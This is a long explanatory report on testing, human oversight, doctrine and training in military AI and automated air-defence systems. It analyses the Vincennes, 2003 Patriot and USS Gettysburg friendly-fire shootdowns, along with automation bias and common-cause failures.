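# Testing, oversight and doctrine in the safe use of military AI

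## What does it mean to use military AI safely?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as picking out a vehicle in drone video or identifying a radar track as an incoming missile. Some of it has been in service since the 1980s, including the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, air-defence systems that can launch missiles without a human command. Newer uses have spread fast. In 2017 the US Department of Defense (since September 2025 also called the Department of War) founded Project Maven to run machine learning over drone footage that its analysts had no time to watch. Stanley (2026), the head of the department's digital and AI office, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, had more than 50,000 users.

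Using a military AI system safely requires both that the system does what its users intend and that what they intend is lawful and prudent, since either condition can hold without the other.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* recounts a case where the users' intention was sound but their system misidentified the target. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew fired at what their equipment had classified as a missile built to destroy air defences. It was a British Tornado jet, and both airmen died. The crew meant to defend their battery against an incoming missile, which would have been lawful and reasonable.

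The opposite failure can happen without a malfunction. In *Help Wanted*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carol Kuntz imagines software that recognises Russian tanks very accurately, in an operation where a member of the US coalition also drives Russian tanks. Using it to find enemies would be a mistake even though it works as built. The error lies in choosing that tool for that operation, so making the software more accurate would not help, even if the commander intends to hit only enemy tanks. Deliberately aiming an accurate weapon at civilians would be a more serious case of the same failure. Testers can measure how well the software recognises Russian tanks, but those measurements don't show which side will be driving them in a given operation.

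### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This is in substance the US military's definition, as set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It depends on the operator's role rather than on how advanced the technology is, so a system from the 1980s, such as Aegis, can qualify. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an Aegis mode named Auto-Special, in which the ship's computer fires at threats that meet preset criteria. A sailor can halt the engagement but does not have to approve it.

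Decision-support systems gather information or recommend targets and actions, but formally leave the decision to a person. Maven is the leading American example. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how an Army corps developed Maven, classifies it as a decision-support system.

An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools along the way. Army Cyber Command's task force trains such agents for jobs like network analysis, runs them in a sandbox (an isolated test network), and then lets them into the Army's part of the defence network, where people check each agent's work and retrain it before the next task. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (DefenseScoop, 2026) quotes the commanding general as saying that none of the agents had strayed and that he means to loosen their limits step by step. His claim that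 none had strayed covers about six months and rests on the command's own account.

Targeting agents are at an earlier stage. In June 2026, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced agents that continuously scan intelligence and offer commanders options within seconds. The department says these agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and it promises testing throughout development and fielding. The word "agent" also covers simpler tools. Stanley counts over 60,000 agents on the department's general-purpose AI platform, including some that look up passages of the US Code.

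### From sensor to strike

An error in a strike can start years before anyone fires, and several people have a chance to stop it. One example is an imagined attack on a missile launcher, run through Maven roughly as Probasco and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describe.

The developer first trains a vision model on labelled images. If few of those images show launchers under netting or in snow, the model will miss such launchers, and the developer is best placed to notice the gap. The model then goes to a tester. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven in exercises named Scarlet Dragon, on a 90-day cycle of development, testing and feedback. Soldiers, developers and evaluators worked through the whole targeting process together, starting with simple simulations and ending with live rounds at practice targets. A tester who sees the model fail in these exercises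 can send it back to the developer or report the conditions in which it should not be used.

An approving official then decides whether the system enters service. For autonomous weapons, US policy (Directive 3000.09) calls for three senior officials to sign off before development and three again before fielding. The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons, so the Army's network agents don't go through that review, and decision-support software such as Maven appears not to either.

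The engagement itself begins when video from a drone or satellite flows into Maven, which in one command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The vision model draws a yellow box round an object. An operator, here an intelligence analyst, confirms or rejects the label, which is the first human check on this target. The targeting staff fix its location and ask whether it is a lawful target and how urgent it is. Maven then lists the aircraft or batteries that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need, and an operator picks one. The request goes up the chain of command, and a commander approves or refuses it. After the strike, analysts study new video for damage. If they find a mistake, it is too late to undo the strike, but they may prevent a mistaken strike on the next target.

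How many of those checks remain depends on how a force sets up the system. After conversations in May 2026 with Palantir, which builds the platform, Rozouvan reported in *Special Report*, written for the defence publisher Janes, that parts of the platform can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the software links sensor to weapon. One approval then takes the place of several. The pace of decisions matters too. Probasco found that a Maven cell of roughly 20 people could match one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, and that Army leaders hoped for a thousand targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 made all thousand, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, covering all the steps from the yellow box to the approval.

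### Degrees of human control

A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until that person approves, and "on the loop" when the system acts unless the person stops it. Patriot and Aegis can work either way. Their crews are in the loop when they identify every radar track by hand, let the computer identify tracks, or let it nominate targets for a human to engage. They are on the loop when they let the computer fire while a human watches.

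A person can be in the loop without steering the weapon. US policy counts a "fire and forget" missile as having a human in the loop because a person chose the target before the missile began guiding itself. The policy requires every system to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting.

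The labels describe who may act, which is different from who actually decides. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong output, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no alert came. An analyst makes an error of commission by confirming a yellow box that the system has wrongly drawn round a school bus. If the analyst misses a launcher because it is in a corner of the image with no box, that is an error of omission. Requiring human approval cannot catch the second error, because the system flagged nothing there to approve.

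Armed forces try to govern all this with written guidance and orders. Doctrine is official guidance on how forces fight and use their equipment, such as which mode an air-defence crew should prefer. On Aegis ships, a doctrine is also a rule programmed into the combat system, such as one that automatically removes weather clutter from the display. Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where and against whom force may be used. Commanders write them for a particular theatre and can change them quickly, partly to prevent fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces). Kuntz cites a proposal to extend them to software, so that a targeting algorithm could run in an operation only if the defence secretary had approved rules of engagement that explicitly allowed it. Such a rule might catch a case like her coalition with the Russian tanks.

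A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions in which evidence shows that it works. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps found a limit of one such envelope when a Maven algorithm still worked but performed less well as the weather changed. They went to the developers, who improved it across different conditions. Under US policy, weapons must be designed to break off an engagement or seek the operator's input if they cannot complete it within the time, area and other constraints the commander intended. If machine learning or anything else changes how a weapon operates, testers must examine it again, because the earlier evidence was about a different system.

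### Why several safeguards can fail together

With so many people able to stop an error, wrongful strikes should be very rare. The standard account of how they still happen comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) pictures each safeguard as a slice of Swiss cheese. Some slices are engineered (alarms, automatic shutdowns), some are people, and some are procedures. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move about. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

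Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, such as an operator confirming the wrong track. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and senior managers leave behind, often years earlier, such as an untrustworthy alarm or too few staff on a shift. People can find and repair latent conditions before anything goes wrong, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. Reason was writing for doctors, but the model fits weapons well enough. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US defence secretary, concluded that the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 generally involved "a complex chain of events and failures", and added that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes.

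However, the picture of separate slices can mislead if the slices share a hole. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines common-cause failures as failures of several items that result from a single cause but would otherwise be considered independent. It notes that they make redundancy less effective.

Extra reviewers add less protection when they all rely on the same information. Suppose that three reviewers each miss one wrong target in ten, independently. The probability that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Now suppose that in one case out of a hundred the mistake is in a database that all three consult, so they all miss it. The probability of a miss becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, about 1.1 per cent, which is eleven times higher. Adding a fourth reviewer who consults the same database lowers it only to about 1.0 per cent. These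 numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar from industry. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has generally concluded from operating experience that common-cause failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable.

Stanley praises Maven's main attraction, a "single-pane-of-glass" that everyone shares, from the forward-deployed operator to the president. CSIS notes that before Maven, analysts moved between disconnected systems and even carried printouts from one terminal to another. That was slow and caused its own errors, and nobody had designed it to provide independent checks. But a stale entry in a shared picture reaches everyone who might otherwise have caught it.

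### Design and organisation

Reason's latent conditions come from both engineers and managers, and much of the argument about military AI is over which matter more. Design factors are what engineers build into a system: the algorithm, the interface, the limits on its actions and the data links. Organisational factors are how people test, teach, supervise, authorise and maintain it. Kahn and colleagues add a separate category for the individual user, including their experience and confidence. In an armed force, though, much of what a user knows about a weapon comes from training, which the organisation provides.

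Technical design and organisational practice both affect how an operator responds to a warning on a screen. Engineers choose the warning's colour and position, and training determines whether the operator treats it as an order or a suggestion. The Defense Science Board listed Patriot's "operating philosophy, protocols, displays, and software" as a single shortfall, and held that giving operators more control would require changes in software, displays and training. An Aegis doctrine is also hard to classify as purely technical or organisational, because it is a line of programming that does nothing until a crew activates it. Organisational practice can also change the technology itself. When soldiers of the 18th Airborne complained about the weather, an organisational habit of listening to users led to a change in the algorithm.

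One way to study the question is to compare different organisations using similar technology, and then similar organisations using different technology. Kahn and colleagues give an example of each. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have closely similar automatic functions, but the two services have staffed, trained and governed them differently. Airbus and Boeing crews are both highly trained, but their airliners reflect different design philosophies. An Airbus's flight computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits, while a Boeing pilot gets a warning and can override it.

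Neither pair is a controlled experiment. A ship and a land battery face different traffic and threats, so organisation may not be the only reason their records differ, and fatal accidents are too few in all four cases to support fine comparisons. The airliners also suggest that the effect of one factor may depend on the others. Both designs have very good safety records, which Kahn and colleagues attribute to each manufacturer applying its philosophy consistently across design, training and operations. If they are right, the same cockpit could be safe or dangerous depending on the airline's training.

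## Why did Patriot and Aegis crews shoot down friendly and civilian aircraft?

Between 1988 and 2024, American crews using Patriot and Aegis shot down at least four aircraft that posed no threat to them. USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks of each other in 2003. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was escorting. The official inquiries into these incidents show in unusual detail how a crew's actions, training and equipment can together lead it to fire on the wrong target.

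### Similar modes, different habits

The automatic functions of Patriot and Aegis that Kahn and colleagues compared are nearly the same at each step. Both systems rely partly on identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft by radio and recognises friendly replies.

| What the computer does | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| Displays the track; a person decides whether it is friendly, unknown or hostile | Manual identification | Manual identification |
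| Assigns the identity itself | Three doctrines that the crew can activate separately: one sends IFF queries within a chosen area, one assigns identities, one removes false tracks | A single automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats; a person must fire | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
| Fires at threats that meet preset criteria; a person can stop it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

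The Navy and the Army staffed these modes differently and gave their crews different instructions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Two people in a van ran a Patriot battery's engagements. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led its study of human performance in the 2003 shootdowns. He writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the Army tended to put inexperienced soldiers in those positions. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.)

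The written guidance differed too. The Army's 2002 Patriot manual made automatic engagement the default because a crew has very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that their IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible onto a contact that did not reply. If time was short, they had to assume the contact was an enemy.

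Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the system and the Navy favoured the human. The evidence for their conclusion about the Army is stronger. The Navy manual came out three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show what that ship's crew had learned. Its advice for a hurried crew also leaves the judgement to a person without making that person more cautious.

The modes may also be less alike than the table suggests. An Aegis crew can automate one part of identification and do the rest themselves. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator could influence an engagement once it was under way. If so, the weapon's design explains some of what looks like Army culture.

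### How automatic fire became Patriot's default

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the engagement rules in Patriot's automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies for the Army suggested that the rules were too "brittle" for this, meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When Patriot entered service in January 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode.

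In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, and critics such as the physicist Theodore Postol disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit, but the Army came home confident. According to Hawley, it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training, and a paper he wrote in 1992 warning about the automatic mode had no effect.

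A series of operational tests showed that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct the problem, and the warnings never reached the training courses or the crews' procedures. Crews went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

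The Army ignored Hawley's advice, and hindsight may well have made his account neater than the events were. But the 2002 manual confirms the change of default, and the Army's own board of inquiry was as harsh as he is. The board criticised training built on "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

### The Tornado

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's mission was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board notes that the system had no assigned role against aircraft. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, and a crew in Kuwait fired on the Tornado under this exception.

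In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy (2013) reconstructs the event from the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to show them the wider air picture.

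Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. As one began to descend, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were broad because the same software had to recognise many kinds of missile around the world, but the inquiry thought they should have covered only the threats known to be in Iraq. The battery then sent an IFF query and got no answer. The inquiry deduced that the aircraft's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, which the cockpit display might not have shown. The navigator had checked the switches, which were set correctly.

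Coalition aircraft also carried a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it, probably in part because it lacked the data link. The crew could therefore recognise a friendly aircraft only by its encrypted IFF reply. This made the dead transponder a common-cause failure. It allowed the computer to label the aircraft a missile, which a valid reply would have prevented, and it left the crew without the reply they needed to catch the error.

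The British inquiry said the crew had about a minute to act, and judged that the system might have reclassified the track if they had waited. Hawley gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different stages of the engagement, but the difference matters because the crew might have had time to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the decision to engage a misidentified track. The Tornado was probably one of these, since the British inquiry describes a crew deciding to launch. The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but nobody had taught them to recognise a false alarm.

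The inquiry found no fault with the soldiers. It attributed the shootdown to the rules of engagement, the missing communications and the approach routes. The Tornado had kept to the speed and height set for its approach, but the planners who chose the route had not accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

### The order to bring launchers to ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any further launch. According to Hawley, batteries kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

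On 2 April electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false track, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten under pressure, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

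There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. This type of Patriot missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target, and the seeker detected an F/A-18 instead. Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying the jet back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004), died instantly.

The Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 report both describe the F/A-18 as an aircraft that Patriot misclassified, but in his later account, the false track existed before the missile found the jet. In that case, engineers would have needed to remove the false track or make the system require confirmation before a change from standby to ready could launch a missile. A better way to tell real aircraft from real missiles would not have helped.

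People who understood that the machine could be wrong had added the second look within days as an organisational safeguard. It failed because it depended on everyone remembering what "ready" meant in automatic mode. The Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

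The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in that war and so no more shootdowns. This is weak evidence that the rule was a good one, because by luck there were also no more missiles to stop. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves no time to ask permission, so the restriction in effect disabled Patriot.

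### Two mistakes in eleven engagements

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, by Hawley's 2007 count. In nine they successfully engaged ballistic missiles, and in the other two they shot down friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent.

Some sources count three incidents. The Defense Science Board includes one in which a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the pilot attacked the radar. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that he bombed it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* identified his aircraft as an F-16. He seems to have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. This was friendly fire, but the battery fired no missile, so the incident doesn't belong in the 18 per cent.

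The percentage is the share of Patriot's shots that were wrong, nearly one in five, not the share of aircraft it misjudged. It depends heavily on how many friends and enemies are in the sky. The Defense Science Board counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of fighting, against nine enemy missiles. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. For only one shot in a hundred to be wrong, with the same nine missiles to hit, Patriot and its crews would have had to shoot down only one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 flights, a rate more than twenty times lower.

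The Board thought the operating method a poor match for the war. A largely automatic protocol suits a heavy missile attack, when most radar contacts are hostile. In Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very rare error had thousands of chances to occur. The Board also found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it.

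Eleven engagements are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for two in eleven runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. Even this interval assumes the engagements were independent, which they weren't, because the crews shared the same training and software.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and came into range. The crew had reason to fear an attack, because intelligence had suggested one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, USS Stark, a year earlier. Kahn and colleagues take this background from the Defense Department's formal 1988 investigation.

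According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off. The crew instead reported that it was military and descending, mistook it for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

The Vincennes crew acted against correct data, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong label. Kahn and colleagues treat the Vincennes case as an example of bias against automation, and as a warning that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under stress.

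Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis worked correctly is open to dispute. They base it on a 2018 article by Anthony Tingle in the naval magazine *Proceedings*, and it is true in that the radar and computer had the correct data, but the crew may not have received that data in a usable form. A later Navy research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, pointed to the design of the Aegis display and to how it interacted with human habits such as confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits a belief one already holds. A crew expecting a diving fighter needs a display that makes a climbing airliner hard to mistake for one. Kahn and colleagues mention this research only in an endnote, though it affects their argument. They use Vincennes to show the limits of an organisation that favours human judgement, but it could equally be an example of bad design.

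Human-factors specialists discussed the shootdown widely, but Hawley reviewed two decades of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot and found no mention of it. The shootdown was a public example of a crew misreading an automated air-defence system, and it happened 15 years before the Army's own Patriot crews killed three airmen.

### USS Gettysburg

The crew of USS Gettysburg made a different mistake about their equipment: they assumed that it was working.

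The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman, but it had hardly worked with them. It spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which describes the Navy investigation released in December 2025. The ships had planned to train together at sea for ten days before deploying, but a shortage of refuelling ships cut this to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). One strike-group official told investigators that the group had no chance to find out that something did not work and try something else.

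Two of the ship's main ways of telling a returning jet from a missile were unreliable. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks. The IFF equipment failed intermittently, sometimes showing old replies or not matching replies to the right track. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says the strike group had left the IFF faults essentially unaddressed.

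On the evening of 21 December the carrier's aircraft attacked Houthi forces in Yemen. Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strike, and its watch team did not properly understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. Link 16 was down for about three hours. Fabey, in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*, notes that the Houthis retaliated sooner than expected and that the strike group spent several hours under attack from drones and cruise missiles. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt the drones and missiles. This surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to say he was worried.

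The jets returned during a watch change. The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was faulty, TWZ reports. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser Gettysburg, which restricted its main radar's coverage, and the radar on the group's early-warning aircraft also had problems. Gettysburg's watchstanders believed that every friendly aircraft was already back on the carrier. So when two Super Hornets (a newer version of the F/A-18) appeared on their screens as "unknown", they mistook them for cruise missiles.

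At about 11.25 p.m. GMT, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea, Gettysburg fired at one of the jets and, about a minute later, at the other. The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected in time. The second crew stayed in their aircraft and lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. The ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

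The strike group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile. Somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the fight for the strike group, gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second, and the time before the first launch mattered more. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

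The investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy relieved him in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. The published investigation leaves out many of its conclusions, including what happened to the others involved.

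The Navy's public explanation is almost entirely about people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not press their objections when a superior was making a mistake. The Aviationist goes further and says that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own account that a malfunctioning IFF was one reason the jets appeared as unknown.

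It is even harder to reconcile with the remarks Navy officers made to reporters, which TWZ describes. The IFF problem also affected types of ship other than cruisers, and it needed a software fix. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, though not all of that money relates to this accident, because sustained combat involving more than 30 warships had revealed a number of faults. But even a crew with perfect teamwork would have been relying on a display that sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft.

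### What the comparison supports

Training and reporting within the services clearly mattered in these cases. In 2003 soldiers trusted Patriot because the Army had taught them to. In 2024 the sailors on watch did not know that their IFF was faulty because of a reporting failure within the Navy, which better engineering would not have fixed.

The cases also show that leaving the final decision to a person can offer little protection, less than a service wary of automation might have expected. Only the F/A-18 in 2003 was clearly shot down by a system firing in automatic mode. Officers on Vincennes and Gettysburg chose to fire, and a soldier probably chose to fire on the Tornado.

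Kahn and colleagues' contrast between a trusting Army and a sceptical Navy, published in November 2024, does not predict the shootdown by the cruiser Gettysburg a month later. The crew relied on an IFF system that was not working, a problem the Navy had warned sailors about in a 1991 manual. When a contact did not identify itself and time was short, the crew treated it as an enemy, as the Navy had told sailors to do in the same manual.

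These cases don't show which service is safer. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in a month. The American Homefront Project (2025) describes accidental shootdowns as rare and names Vincennes as the last one before Gettysburg. That overlooks the Patriot cases but suggests a gap of 36 years for Aegis ships, which had far less to shoot at for most of that time. A fair comparison would need the number of Aegis engagements and the number of friendly flights near them. Air Force Times mentions more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces since October 2023, so the Navy's error rate in that campaign may have been well below 18 per cent, although the number of attempted attacks may differ from the number of shots the Navy fired.

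The crews were also doing different jobs. Patriot crews were watching for ballistic missiles that they would have only seconds to respond to, with many friendly aircraft overhead. Vincennes was in a surface battle near civilian air traffic. Gettysburg was guarding a carrier, and both returning jets and missiles aimed at the carrier would fly towards it.

Comparing earlier and later use of Patriot avoids some of these problems, because the same service operated successive versions of the same weapon. Its guidance first advised against using the automatic mode, but that mode later became the default. In between, the service reduced its crews' experience and training. The shootdowns came after these changes, which suggests that the changes may have contributed. However, the threat had also changed, from aircraft to ballistic missiles, and Patriot saw no combat before 1991 that could serve as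 a baseline.

The nearest thing to an experiment came later, when the Army tried an arrangement like the Navy's. It added a fire coordination centre to the Patriot battalion, similar in concept to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. It tested the centre together with new software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley, who took part as an evaluator, reports that simulated fratricides were still "all-too-frequent". He attributes much of this to poor preparation, since the soldiers had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. If he is right, a larger team and better software add little safety until the crew knows how to use them. But the Army changed the team and the software at the same time and tested them with an under-trained unit, so the result cannot show how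 much either change would have achieved with a well-trained crew.

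## What do doctrine and training change?

The same Patriot battery can fire automatically or wait for a soldier's consent, depending on a setting. Doctrine specifies which setting the crew should use, so a commander can tighten human control over a weapon overnight without changing its equipment or software. Training takes far longer, and it determines whether the crew can make the decisions that doctrine leaves to them well.

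### How a written rule acts on a machine

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) applies the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation to air defence. At level one the computer offers no help. At level five it carries out its own suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it does so unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time. At level ten it acts regardless of the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at about level five and its automatic mode at about level six. Engineers built both modes, and the Army's manual set the default.

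Commanders can also use doctrine to confine automatic fire to certain zones, or to hours when no friendly aircraft are due back. They can let only a senior officer change the mode, and they can list what a crew must check before firing, such as a neighbouring unit's view of the same track.

Patriot went through several such changes after 2003. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still had to approve every Patriot shot, a restriction that dates from the second shootdown. Some units also kept their launchers on standby, although that precaution had not saved the F/A-18. The Army later built a better version of the crews' improvised rule into the weapon, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

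Every check takes time, and some missiles arrive too quickly to allow one. A hypothetical battery faces 20 missiles in a month, and its computer correctly identifies all of them. The computer also labels 12 friendly aircraft as missiles, eight of them in the corridor that aircraft use to return to base. The battery has less than 15 seconds to fire at six of the missiles, between 15 seconds and a minute for eight, and longer for the other six. Five of the 20 missiles come down the return corridor, including two of those that leave less than 15 seconds.

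A crew needs 15 seconds to check a track, and its check exposes three out of four false labels. Headquarters needs a minute and exposes all but one of the 12. Changing only the rule for firing gives these results:

| Rule | Missiles engaged | Missiles missed | Friendly aircraft fired on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire everywhere | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Automatic fire, except in the return corridor, where the crew must consent | 18 | 2 | 6 |
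| Crew must consent everywhere | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Headquarters must approve | 6 | 14 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely to be common. The first tightening spares six aircraft but lets two missiles through. The next spares three more aircraft but lets through four more missiles, and the last spares two more aircraft but lets through another eight missiles. The best row depends on what the missiles carry and where they are heading. The bottom row might be right if most were aimed at empty desert, but few commanders would choose anything but the top row if each missile had a nuclear warhead, as the designers of Safeguard assumed.

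The table also assumes that the crew's check catches some of the computer's errors. If the crew instead approves whatever the computer has labelled a missile, the consent rule still delays firing by 15 seconds and makes the battery miss six missiles, but the battery now fires on all 12 aircraft. That result is worse than letting the machine fire by itself. Hawley concluded from 35 years with Patriot that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

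### Why supervising takes more skill than operating

Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then rely on a person to notice when it is wrong. Hawley and Mares call this the Catch-22 of supervisory control in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (2007). To overrule the computer well, an operator has to understand the air battle about as well as someone fighting it by hand, and know how the computer reaches its conclusions and where it tends to go wrong.

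Supervisors get little practice at either because they mostly watch, whereas someone who identifies tracks manually does so all day and improves. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre and asked for the study of the 2003 shootdowns, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A more reliable machine can make that minute harder. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites experiments in which people checked the underlying information less carefully when automation offered them a decision. It also cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who argued that software that filters information can stop novices from ever seeing the raw patterns that experts learn from.

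Hawley and Mares distinguish routine expertise from adaptive expertise. A crew with routine expertise performs reliably when things are what they appear to be. This kind of expertise can be learned for tasks such as setting up a launcher, where the steps always come in the same order. A crew with adaptive expertise can also recognise when the situation differs from the one it drilled for, and work out what to do. Routine training might teach a crew to engage promptly when the screen shows an anti-radiation missile, but an adaptive crew would also ask why the missile is descending towards a friendly airfield.

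In Klein's account, which Hawley and Mares adopt, experts under time pressure recognise a pattern they have met before, recall what they did about it, and imagine doing it again to see whether it would work. They rarely list options and score them. A crew that has practised only against textbook missiles has only that pattern to recognise. The Defense Science Board therefore wanted Patriot exercises to contain "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares agree but warn that after about three uses trainees recognise a scenario and start to game it, and that a course that simply adds the anomalies of 2003 prepares soldiers only for those anomalies.

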